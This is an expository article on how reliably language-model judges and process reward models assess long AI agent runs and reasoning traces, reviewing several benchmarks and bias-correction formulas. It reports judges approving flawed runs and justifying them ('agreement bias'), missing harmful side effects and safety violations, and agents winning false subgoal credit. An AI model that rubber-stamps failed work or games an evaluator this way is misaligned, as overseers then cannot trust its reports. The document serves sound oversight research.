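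If the threshold stays the same, the checker will still reject most bad records, but often because it flagged the wrong step. It falsely flags 1% of correct steps and catches 75% of wrong ones. In a 100-step record whose only mistake is at step 90, the checker has a 41% chance of reaching that step without a false flag. The chance that it does so and then catches the mistake is 31%. If the only mistake is at step 5, that chance is 72%.

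A checker's mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose it never wrongly flags a step in 90% of correct records, but wrongly flags a tenth of the steps in the other 10%, perhaps because those deliveries use a freight lift that it doesn't recognise. Its average false-flag rate is still 1%, but it passes 90% of correct 100-step records, compared with 37% for a checker whose mistakes are independent. On 10-step records, the two would pass 93% and 90%, which is too close to distinguish reliably with a test on 100 records. Checkers with similar pass rates on short records can therefore have very different pass rates on long ones.

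Correlation is less helpful when the checker misses real mistakes. If a record contains three wrong steps and the checker has an independent 25% chance of missing each, it will miss all three only 1.6% of the time. If it misses them for a shared reason, such as not knowing that desk 214 has moved, it could miss all three up to 25% of the time. Running the same checker again wouldn't help with either kind of shared mistake.

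### Errors in long reasoning traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which measures how well models find mistakes in long written reasoning. It has 1,236 reasoning traces by three early reasoning models, on problems in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has about 4,400 tokens (words or parts of words) and the longest has more than 13,000, though these figures measure the length of text, not of plans.

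Judging every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 first divided each trace into sections, one per subtask. Traces had 16 sections on average and 53 at most. Annotators with postgraduate degrees then recorded whether each section was useful, whether it tried a new approach, and whether it contained a mistake. If a section contained a mistake, they also marked the first wrong line, explained the mistake and corrected it. Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers.

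He et al. tested six process reward models and a range of critics. They scored each by F1, which combines the share of wrong sections it found with the share of flagged sections that were actually wrong. The table shows three of the models, including the best process reward model and the best critic, and gives results for that process reward model at a second threshold.

| Checker | Wrong sections found | Flags that were right | F1 |
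|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (best critic) | 57% | 37% | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model, as critic) | 29% | 33% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (best process reward model) | 30% | 35% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with a threshold that flags more | 74% | 40% | 46 |

In the main test, a process reward model flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. The last row uses a fixed quantile of the scores instead. He and colleagues consider that result too favourable, because a quantile threshold always marks a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. But the change puts the process reward model ahead of every critic, so the comparison between the two kinds of checker depends heavily on the threshold.

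The critics got clearly worse on longer traces. Several did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all had declined by 4,000 to 7,000. The process reward models were steadier, which He and colleagues attribute to the fact that these models score one section at a time, while a critic has to process the entire trace at once. They may also have been steadier partly because their scores were lower overall, which left them less accuracy to lose. Longer traces may also come from harder problems, which would make their mistakes harder to find at any length.

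The engineers would also need to know how many correct long records a checker rejects. DeltaBench provides little evidence about this because He and colleagues deliberately selected traces that were likely to contain mistakes. Still, a checker can be useful without a threshold if people read the sections it scores lowest. In 49% of traces, the section that the best process reward model scored lowest contained a mistake. The five lowest-scoring sections included, on average, 83% of the mistakes that five sections could have covered. However, ranking the sections with mistakes among the lowest five would probably be harder in a trace with 53 sections than in one with 16.

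### Errors in records of tool use

The models tested in DeltaBench are now old, but newer ones also struggle with longer records. AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 records of agents answering questions, searching the web, calling software tools and serving customers. Two people independently labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of them. The neutral label is for steps such as a reasonable search that finds nothing.

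After a wrong step, the annotators also labelled every later step that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. If the robot picks up the wrong parcel at step 10, the steps in which it carries that parcel to the right desk are also labelled wrong, even if it carries it carefully.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models on two measures. Step accuracy is the share of all steps that a model labels correctly. First-error accuracy is the share of records in which it identifies the exact first wrong step, or correctly reports that there isn't one. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with explicit reasoning, scored 81.6% on step accuracy and 65.8% on first-error accuracy.

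On the longest quarter of the records from each source, step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.49 points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 10.79 to 21.67 points. The Gemini version that reasoned before answering lost much less accuracy than the version that didn't. This suggests reasoning can help with long records, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Across records of all lengths, GPT-5.2 with reasoning labelled 71.0% of steps correctly, compared with 74.8% for its chat version.

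First-error accuracy drops more than step accuracy partly because of how the two are calculated. Suppose a 40-step record first goes wrong at step 10, every later step depends on that mistake, and a judge labels steps 1 to 13 as correct and the rest as wrong. It gets 36 of the 40 steps right, a step accuracy of 90%, but scores zero for finding the first error. A single false flag at step 3 would also make it miss the first error, while adding only one mislabeled step, and longer records have more steps where a false flag can occur.

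Another reason, Fan and colleagues suggest, is that an early mistake causes later ones that are easier to recognise. For example, a parcel on the wrong desk is obvious, but the cause might be a digit misread 30 steps earlier. In the customer-service records, first errors also tended to come later, often when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. A judge then has to accept many correct steps before it reaches the mistake.

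Some of the fall in first-error accuracy may reflect a higher proportion of failed runs among the long records, rather than length itself. Agents that were failing often kept trying, so failed records were longer on average in three of the four sources. The judges also tended to be too generous, which helps their scores on records without mistakes, where flagging nothing is the correct answer.

The records in the longest quarter also aren't very long. In the customer-service set, that quarter starts at roughly 15 steps, and in one of the question-answering sources, most of its records have 4 to 7 steps. AgentProcessBench shows that judges already lose accuracy at these lengths, but it can't show how they would do on 100 steps.

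### Subgoals over hundreds of steps

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer records, in which agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The researchers divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. They used subgoals instead of asking for the first wrong step because such tasks usually have many acceptable routes. People labelled which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. The labelling took 5 to 20 hours per task.

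The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was close to human reviewers on some of these questions and far from them on others. The step figures are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and "no" answers.

| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
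| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Was the subgoal complete by the end? (% correct) | 94.1 | 95.6 |

Finding the first unfinished subgoal would narrow a failure to one part of the run, and these figures suggest a good judge can often find it. The judge is much less reliable at identifying which steps within that part were useless, which is closer to what the robot's engineers want to know. More reasoning didn't solve this. Without reasoning, the same model scored 67.5 on whether subgoals were possible. It already called too few subgoals impossible, and at the highest reasoning setting it called even fewer impossible.

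Subgoals reduce the number of verdicts that have to be right, but the chance of getting them all right still falls as the number of subgoals grows. If a judge is right about each subgoal 94.1% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about all nine in 58% of tasks. For a human reviewer who is right 95.6% of the time, the figure is 67%. The real figures are probably higher, since mistakes are likely to cluster in difficult tasks.

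The risk of false completions also grows with the number of steps an agent spends on a subgoal. Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as complete if the judge marks any step as having completed it. Suppose a judge wrongly does so at 0.5% of the steps aimed at an unfinished subgoal. The chance of a false completion is then 2.5% if the agent spends 5 steps on the subgoal and 26% if it spends 60. An agent that persists with a subgoal it can't complete might receive credit for it, unless the judge's errors are strongly correlated.

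These scores average over records of all lengths, so they could hide worse performance on the longest ones. Wang and colleagues also sent each complete record in a single request, with up to hundreds of screenshots, and only the GPT-5.6 models could process it. Requests to other models, including Claude and Gemini, failed because of the amount of data, number of images or input length. An engineer could split a long record into parts, but the judge might then not see the earlier step that explains a later failure.

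### Training on whole prefixes

Jia and colleagues tried to improve error-finding without step labels. Their method, LCA, treats a prefix as wrong if it contains a mistake. If step 7 is the first wrong step, the prefixes ending at steps 1 to 6 are correct and those ending at step 7 or later are wrong. The training data show only whether the final answer was right, so the method has to use that outcome to learn which prefixes are wrong.

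The model gives each prefix an error probability pₜ, and LCA combines these into one probability for the record:

Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / Σ e^(pⱼ/α)

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight. For four prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is 0.65 when α is 1, between the average of 0.5 and the maximum of 0.9. A smaller α brings the result closer to the maximum. Jia and colleagues also tried the maximum itself, which seems more natural because one wrong prefix makes the record wrong, but the model learned to judge only the complete record and gave every earlier prefix a meaningless score.

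ProcessBench is a set of maths solutions in which people marked the first mistake. Its score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy in locating the first mistake in wrong ones. LCA averaged 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the best rival trained on the same model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 37.6, compared with 30.9. However, LCA with the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the best rival on both sets of olympiad-level problems.

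Jia and colleagues tested LCA only on records that typically had fewer than a few dozen steps, and they say it is uncertain whether the method would work with hundreds or thousands. The formula gives a reason for doubt. Suppose a record's only mistake is in the last step, and the model scores every prefix perfectly, with 0 for the correct ones and 1 for the last. With α at 1, the combined error probability is 23% for a 10-step record and 2.7% for a 100-step one. Training would penalize this low figure and push up the scores of all the prefixes, including the 99 correct ones.

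Reducing α to 0.2 raises the two figures to 94% and 60%. But if α is too small, almost all the weight goes to a single prefix and the model learns little from the others. Jia and colleagues chose α for their main experiments using the first-error labels in one part of ProcessBench. To choose it the same way for 100-step records, engineers would need people to mark the first mistake in a set of them.

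## Judging whether a long agent run succeeded

Often the engineers only need to know whether a complete delivery run succeeded, not where it went wrong. This is enough to compare two versions of the robot or to pick successful runs for training. The record already shows what happened, so the hard part is finding the few entries, among hundreds, that show whether the run succeeded.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) includes a 115-action example from graphic design. The task is to make a logo with a triangular accent in Inkscape and GIMP. In the recording, someone draws a pentagon instead, then recolours it and exports the logo as instructed. The run ends with a finished logo, and nearly all of its actions are what the user wanted. A judge will detect the failure only if it checks the shape against the instruction.

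A judge that misses evidence can be too strict or too lenient, depending on what it does when it finds nothing, and researchers have found both kinds of mistake. Suppose a delivery has five requirements, such as the right parcel, the right desk and arrival before noon. The judge finds the evidence for each requirement 95% of the time in a short record and 80% of the time in a long one. If it accepts a run only after confirming all five, it accepts 77% of the good short runs and 33% of the good long ones. If it instead accepts every run in which it finds no violation, it never rejects a good run, but it accepts 5% of the short runs with one violation and 20% of the long ones.

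### Successful runs that judges reject

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark from some of the same researchers, contains 1,302 runs by agents that use websites, with verdicts from human experts and language-model judges. Lù and colleagues report that more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) quotes an analysis of the same data that divides the runs into thirds by length. The analysis gives each judge's sensitivity, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

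| Judge | Sensitivity, shortest third | Sensitivity, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 48% |

If these figures are right, GPT-4o recognised almost nine in ten of the short successes but little more than a third of the long ones. Someone who checked it only on short runs and then used it on long ones would conclude that agents fail at long tasks much more often than they do.

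These figures come second-hand from Ameur and colleagues, who neither name the original analysis nor repeated it. They warn that it doesn't show that length alone caused the fall. The longest third includes runs that reached a limit on the number of steps. An agent might complete its task and then keep clicking until it reached the limit, and a judge could treat the lack of a proper ending as a sign of failure. The longer runs probably also came from harder tasks. To isolate length, researchers would have to give judges longer and shorter versions of the same run. Ameur and colleagues have registered a plan for such an experiment but haven't carried it out.

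### Failed runs that judges accept

Longer runs can also be easier to judge, because an agent stuck in a loop leaves a long record of an obvious failure. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that agents in some failed AgentRewardBench runs repeated the same actions in long loops or ran into "page not found" errors caused by bugs in the test software. They caution that weak agents and faulty environments make failures trivial to spot, which makes judges look better than they are.

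A judge's overall accuracy can rise as runs get longer even while its sensitivity, the share of successful runs it accepts, falls sharply. Suppose 60 of 100 short deliveries succeed, and the judge accepts 88% of the successes and rejects 80% of the failures. It judges about 85 of the 100 runs correctly. Now suppose only 10 of 100 long deliveries succeed, and most of the failures are obvious. If the judge accepts 36% of the successes and rejects 95% of the failures, it judges about 89 correctly. A judge that rejected every long run without reading it would get 90 correct.

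For their own tests, Andrade and colleagues repaired several of the bugs and used stronger agents. They collected about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, and OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and tested judges from several model families. The judges strongly tended to approve flawed runs, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. The table shows specificity, the share of failed runs that a judge rejected. In the "two-step" columns, the judge used a method that Andrade and colleagues developed to reduce the bias.

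| Judge | VisualWebArena | VisualWebArena, two-step | OSWorld | OSWorld, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 71% | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 81% | 86% | 92% |

The judges' reasoning often justified flawed runs. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest product of a certain kind. The agent put an item in the basket without comparing prices or checking out, but the judge approved the run and argued that it was correct. Taking the most common of eight verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash only raised its specificity on VisualWebArena from 47% to 48%, since a vote can't correct a mistake the model makes most of the time.

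In the two-step method, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such a task. It then reads the run and compares it with this description. For the shopping task, the description would probably mention sorting by price, so the missing step would stand out. When Andrade and colleagues asked for the description and the verdict together, the method worked less well because the judge tended to fit its description to what the agent had done. With the two-step method, judges also rejected somewhat more of the successful runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity on VisualWebArena fell from 90% to 84%.

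All three judges rejected more of the failed runs in OSWorld, where the agent succeeded at 22% of its tasks, than in VisualWebArena, where a different agent succeeded at 47%. The two environments differ in other ways, but Andrade and colleagues also report that agreement bias is generally worse when the agent is strong relative to the judge. A judge that did well on long runs by a weak agent may therefore do badly on equally long runs by a stronger one, whose failures are more like the pentagon than like a loop. Agents have improved a lot since these experiments, so older results on long failed runs could easily be too optimistic.

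The reference verdicts can be wrong, too. VisualWebArena uses scripts to decide whether a run succeeded, and the original scripts accepted only 58% of the runs that human experts considered successful. After Andrade and colleagues corrected the scripts, the figure rose to 92%. Comparing a judge with the original scripts would have counted many correct acceptances as errors.

### Choosing the better of two runs

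Sometimes the engineers have two attempts at the same delivery and want to know which is better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, Plan-RewardBench, in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. It contains 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that call software tools, and both runs in a pair have the same task and tools. Many of the worse runs are plausible near misses. Some are natural mistakes, while others come from small edits to a good run, such as dropping one of the user's constraints.

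Wang and colleagues compared two main kinds of evaluator. A pairwise judge is a language model that reads both runs and chooses one. A scalar reward model rates each run separately, and the run with the higher rating wins. They gave every pairwise judge each pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first run would score 50%.

The evaluators' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for the pairwise judges, probably because they have to process two runs at once, and declined more smoothly for the scalar models.

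The result for inputs above 32,000 tokens is probably based on very few pairs. The longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must contain two runs, and the average run has only about 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, depending on the type of task. With ten such pairs, a judge that guessed would get four or fewer right 38% of the time. With more than a dozen pairwise judges, we would expect several to score below chance by luck.

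Wang and colleagues also grouped the pairs by number of turns, which is closer to plan length than the number of tokens is.

| Turns | Accuracy, language-model judges | Accuracy, scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, the language-model judges did better on the longest runs than on the shortest, while the scalar models were close to chance. That is nearly the opposite of the pattern for tokens. But the types of task differ between the rows. Most of the shortest runs probably come from tasks in which the agent should have noticed that none of its tools would help. These runs average only two turns, but they are hard to judge for reasons unrelated to length. Some judges preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that simply answered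 the question.

Comparisons within one type of task avoid part of this problem. Wang and colleagues divided planning tasks into easy and hard ones by number of turns and complexity of constraints. Among tasks with a single user request, the easy ones averaged about 7 turns and the hard ones about 14. All twelve general-purpose language models did worse on the hard ones. GPT-5, for example, fell from 84% to 62%. Of the six scalar models, three did worse and three did better. Among tasks with several user requests, the hard ones averaged 21 turns, and GPT-5 fell from 64% on the easy ones to 46% on the hard ones. There were only 73 of these hard pairs, so 46% is within the range expected from guessing. Both the extra turns and the more complex constraints could have contributed to these falls.

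Some of the judges' mistakes can only happen in long runs. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. If someone tells the robot at action 20 to take the parcel to desk 301 instead of desk 214, such a judge might approve a delivery to desk 214. In tasks that the agent should have refused, judges often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a run if everything before it had gone well.

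People also agreed less when comparing runs on the longer types of task. Wang and colleagues produced the reference answers mainly with other language models, then had two people independently assess 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for refusals and 0.81 for unhelpful tools, but 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for planning, the two categories with most of the long runs. Part of the judges' difficulty with these tasks may therefore come from pairs in which the better run isn't clear.

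A judge with modest accuracy can still improve an agent's results. Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy on Plan-RewardBench, at 70%. Wang and colleagues used it to choose among four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark. The overall score rose from 48.7 with the first attempt to 55.1, about half the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. But the engineers couldn't use such a judge to certify a particular delivery, because the best of four attempts may still be a failure.

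### One recording, two instructions

In AgentRewardBench, longer runs may fail more often or more obviously, so length and outcome are hard to separate. Lù and colleagues largely avoid this problem in AgentHorizon by using the same recordings as examples of both success and failure.

The method starts with two similar instructions, such as "leave the parcel on desk 214" and "hand the parcel to the person at desk 214". A person carries out each one and records it. Each recording is a success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other, though it still looks like a competent, complete run. Professional annotators used this method to make 850 recordings of computer tasks in 112 desktop applications.

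Reviewers then checked every combination. They kept all 850 swapped ones as failures but excluded 327 (38%) of the 850 intended successes because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, even though the people recorded had tried to follow the instructions. The remaining 523 successes are probably the clearer cases, so judges may find good runs harder to recognise in practice.

The resulting 1,373 items have a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. A step here is a single action, such as a click, a scroll or some typing, so these records are much longer than most of those in earlier benchmarks. Lù and colleagues also tested which parts of a record a judge needs:

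- With the screenshots and the list of actions but no instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B accepted about 99% of the runs, whether or not the instructions had been swapped. The failures therefore look as complete as the successes.
- With the instruction and only the final screenshot, balanced accuracy was 49%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.
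- With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, it was 58%.

The evidence that separates success from failure is therefore usually in the screenshots from the middle of the run.

Lù and colleagues had three other models judge each item eight times to find the most difficult ones. Items with 18 or fewer correct verdicts out of 24 went into the hard subset, which has 528 items. Another 683 went into an easier subset, and the remaining 162 are for developing judges.

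Lù and colleagues report record lengths for the two subsets but not accuracy by number of steps. The median is 122 steps in the hard subset and 118 in the easier one, and the longest tenth of records have at least 195 and 179 steps respectively. If length were the main reason for the three models' mistakes, the hard subset should contain much longer records. Among records of roughly 100 to 200 steps, the difference between the two instructions seems to matter more. AgentHorizon has too few short records to show how much harder a 120-step record is to judge than a 10-step one.

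### Reading every screenshot or searching for the right ones

A judge can receive a whole record in one request, or use software tools to search the record and open selected screenshots. Lù and colleagues tested both approaches. The table gives results on the hard subset, with sensitivity and specificity in brackets.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Balanced accuracy, whole record at once |
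|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% (72%, 90%) | 68.6% (56%, 81%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% (66%, 90%) | 77.4% (70%, 85%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% (75%, 65%) | 77.6% (94%, 62%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 46.8% (62%, 32%) | 60.1% (63%, 57%) |

GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge overall. Tools raised its balanced accuracy by 12 points but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7 and Gemma 4 31B's by 13. When Qwen, a small model that anyone can download, read the whole record, it did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did by either method.

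A judge that searches a record looks at fewer screenshots in more detail. To fit a whole record into one request, Lù and colleagues shrank every screenshot to 512 × 332 pixels and, for some models, also combined them in groups of four. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per record on average, Qwen 3.6 27B opened 6, and Gemma 4 31B opened one, the minimum requested in the judge's instructions.

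Suppose a judge opens screenshots at random from a record of 121. If the decisive evidence appears in only one of them, a judge that opens 12 has a 10% chance of seeing it, and a judge that opens 6 has a 5% chance. If the evidence stays on the screen for 20 steps, the chances rise to 90% and 67%. Real judges do better because they read the list of actions first and can choose which screenshots to open. But the number of screenshots opened doesn't fully explain the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 opened only about 8 per record and scored 76.0%, while Gemini opened 30 and scored 77.7%.

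The pentagon stays on the canvas for much of the run, but a message to the wrong people might appear in only a few screenshots. This could be one reason judges were especially bad at identifying harmful side effects. In one such run, the agent completed its work but posted the update to a channel that everyone in the organisation could read, which the user hadn't requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 with tools rejected the run and correctly named the problem in 24% of cases with a harmful side effect, but in 78% of cases where the agent did not achieve the main goal. No other judge with tools exceeded 12% on side effects. Some of these figures are low partly because judges rejected the run but put the mistake in the wrong category.

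Lù and colleagues point out that giving a judge tools also changes the software around it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of searching. That software matters a lot for some models. Qwen 3.6 27B scored between 51% and 72% with three different programs, while GPT-5.5 scored 77% and 81% with two. The choice of items may also put judges with tools at a disadvantage, because the three models that defined the hard subset used tools. On the easier subset, tools lowered Qwen's score by only about 2 points, compared with 7 on the hard one.

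AgentHorizon also doesn't cover loops, crashes or gradual drift, which may be common in real agents' long runs and are often easier to notice. The engineers therefore can't use its figures to work out how often a judge would be wrong about their own robot's deliveries.

### When few long runs succeed

Even if a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same as runs get longer, its approval becomes less trustworthy, because agents usually succeed less often at long tasks. Suppose the robot has an independent 80% chance of success in each 10-action stretch of a delivery. The engineers use a judge that matches GPT-5.5's best figures from the hard subset, accepting 72% of successes and rejecting 90% of failures.

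| Actions | Deliveries that succeed | Accepted deliveries that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 97% |
| 50 | 33% | 78% |
| 100 | 11% | 46% |

If the engineers trained the robot on the 100-action deliveries that this judge accepted, more than half of their examples would be failures. To avoid this, they would need a judge that rejects far more than 90% of failed long runs. Measuring the judge's specificity on 10-action deliveries wouldn't be enough, because a robot that fails a 100-action delivery may have done almost everything right.

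## How to test an evaluator on longer plans

The engineers therefore need tests on long deliveries. But comparing a judge's accuracy on 10-action and 100-action deliveries won't isolate the effect of length, because long deliveries also tend to be harder, fail more often and involve more rooms and desks. They may also come from more capable versions of the robot, since robots that fail at short deliveries aren't given long ones.

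### What else changes with length

A change in the failure rate alone can affect a judge's accuracy. Suppose again that the robot has an independent 80% chance of success in each 10-action stretch. At every plan length, a strict judge accepts 70% of successes and rejects 90% of failures, while a lenient judge accepts 90% of successes and rejects 70% of failures.

| Actions | Deliveries that succeed | Accuracy, strict judge | Accuracy, lenient judge |
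|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 74% | 86% |
| 50 | 33% | 83% | 77% |
| 100 | 11% | 88% | 72% |

The strict judge appears to improve as plans get longer and the lenient one appears to get worse, although neither has changed. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately at each length avoids this problem.

Those two rates can still shift for reasons other than length, because the number of actions in a finished run partly depends on how the run went. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 13% to 83% longer on average than their successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. In *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on a family of computer-use agents, failed runs often continued until they reached the 100-action limit. Some very short runs also failed because the agent answered too early. A group of long runs may therefore consist mostly of runs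 in which the agent got stuck.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks, and found that the relationship between run length and success depended on the comparison. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. When different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer, perhaps because the agents that gathered more context and tested their work more often also succeeded more often. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, since the tasks differ in the first and the agents differ in the second.

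Engineers can avoid part of this problem by sorting tasks by the length of their shortest solution, which doesn't depend on how a particular agent behaves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does this for web agents, and separately counts the plausible but wrong items in each task. All six agents did worse as the number of wrong items rose. They generally did worse on tasks with longer solutions too, but the two strongest agents maintained their performance up to greater solution lengths than the others.

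A judge's reliability also depends on which agent it is judging, as Andrade and colleagues found with web and desktop tasks. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code changes that 35 agents wrote for 250 software issues, and compared the verdicts with the results of each project's own tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed changes and 69% of another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed changes from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The judges saw only the final code, not a record of the run, and the tests can be wrong.

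The cleanest test would change only the length of a run. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines one such test, which adds repeated steps to a correct run and checks whether a judge prefers the longer version. The paper gives no results for it, and a judge may find it easier to skip 40 repeated steps than to read 40 real ones.

### Subtracting the flags on clean runs

Another approach is to put a known mistake into good runs of different lengths and compare how often the judge flags the runs with and without it. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the faulty 10-action runs and 5% of the good ones, and flags 80% of the faulty 50-action runs and 45% of the good ones. The mistake then raises the flag rate by 55 percentage points in the short runs but by only 35 in the long ones, even though the judge flags a larger share of the faulty long runs.

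Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, calls this difference paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on the clean runs they came from

A judge that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing.

Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where a scripted agent handles each refund request correctly in six steps. A program then makes one edit to a run, such as deleting the check on whether the customer is eligible, and replays the remaining actions so that the record shows what the environment would have returned. Mohammadi tested 50 of these edited runs for each of six types of fault, alongside 100 clean runs.

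One judge, a language model with 14 billion parameters, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the judge could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged their clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero.

Flag rates differed between fault types because of the requests in which the faults occurred. The judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed the request to a person because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Fault types that can occur only when a refund is due therefore had the highest flag rates. An engineer who tested a delivery judge with one kind of mistake in short runs and another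 in long runs could mistake the same effect for an effect of length.

When the same model saw all the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its paired discrimination was about zero.

Even the good result leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. With no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval still extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty and the true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the runs the judge flagged would contain a fault.

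Mohammadi's scripted runs are all short, so they provide no evidence about length. To test length this way, the engineers would need to inject the same mistake into correct deliveries of 10, 30 and 50 actions. Injected mistakes may also be easier to find than real ones. The step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 injected early stops, but only 6 of 13 early stops by a real agent. Swapping the instructions of two competent runs, as Lù and colleagues did, produces more natural failures and allows the same subtraction.

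### Error rates carried over from short runs

Once engineers know a judge's sensitivity s₀ and specificity t₀, they can correct its estimate of how often the robot succeeds. If the judge accepts a share q of the runs, the corrected success rate is

(q + t₀ − 1) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on short deliveries. On long deliveries, specificity is still 0.9, but the judge misses more of the evidence and its sensitivity falls to 0.6. If the robot succeeds in half of its long deliveries, the judge accepts 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of them. Correcting this figure with the short-delivery rates gives (0.35 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 31%. The correction therefore increases the underestimate from 15 points to 19.

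Ameur and colleagues derive a general formula for this error, which they call transport bias. If θ is the true success rate, and s and t are the judge's actual sensitivity and specificity on the new runs, then

bias = [θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

For the long deliveries, this is [0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) + 0.5 × 0] / 0.8 = −0.1875, which is the 19-point error. The formula assumes that a verdict depends on the run and its outcome, not on which agent produced the run. It gives the error that remains no matter how many short runs are labelled.

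A correct estimate at one success rate doesn't show that the calibration still holds. If specificity had also fallen to 0.6, the two changes would cancel and the corrected rate would be the true 50%. But if the robot then succeeded in only 20% of long deliveries, the same correction would give 42.5%.

Transport bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second version of the robot succeeds 40% of the time, and its runs are short enough for the calibration to hold, so its corrected rate is also 40%. The first version succeeds 50% of the time but has a corrected rate of 31%, so it looks worse than the second. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that testing more tasks reduces random error in such comparisons but doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors.

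Li measured how much this matters with real agents by using a judge's error rates on one version of a coding agent to correct the judge's score for the next version. The correction raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5. Among the web agents in AgentRewardBench, correcting the score for one agent with the judge's error rates on another raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7.

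The increase for coding agents was so large partly because the judges accepted many failures. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, typically accepted about 90% of the working changes and 66% of the failed ones. The divisor in the correction is then about 0.25, so any change in the error rates has four times the effect. These comparisons were between agents, but the formula also applies to comparisons between plan lengths.

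### An interval instead of an estimate

If the engineers don't know the outcomes of any long deliveries, they can't calculate s or t for those deliveries. Ameur and colleagues show that they can still bound the overall success rate. In their example, 80% of an agent's runs are of kinds for which the judge's error rates are known. Successes among these runs make up 44.5% of all runs. The other 20% could all have failed or all have succeeded, so the overall success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%.

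The true rate in the example was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all runs gave 43.1%, which is lower than the overall rate would be if every uncovered run had failed.

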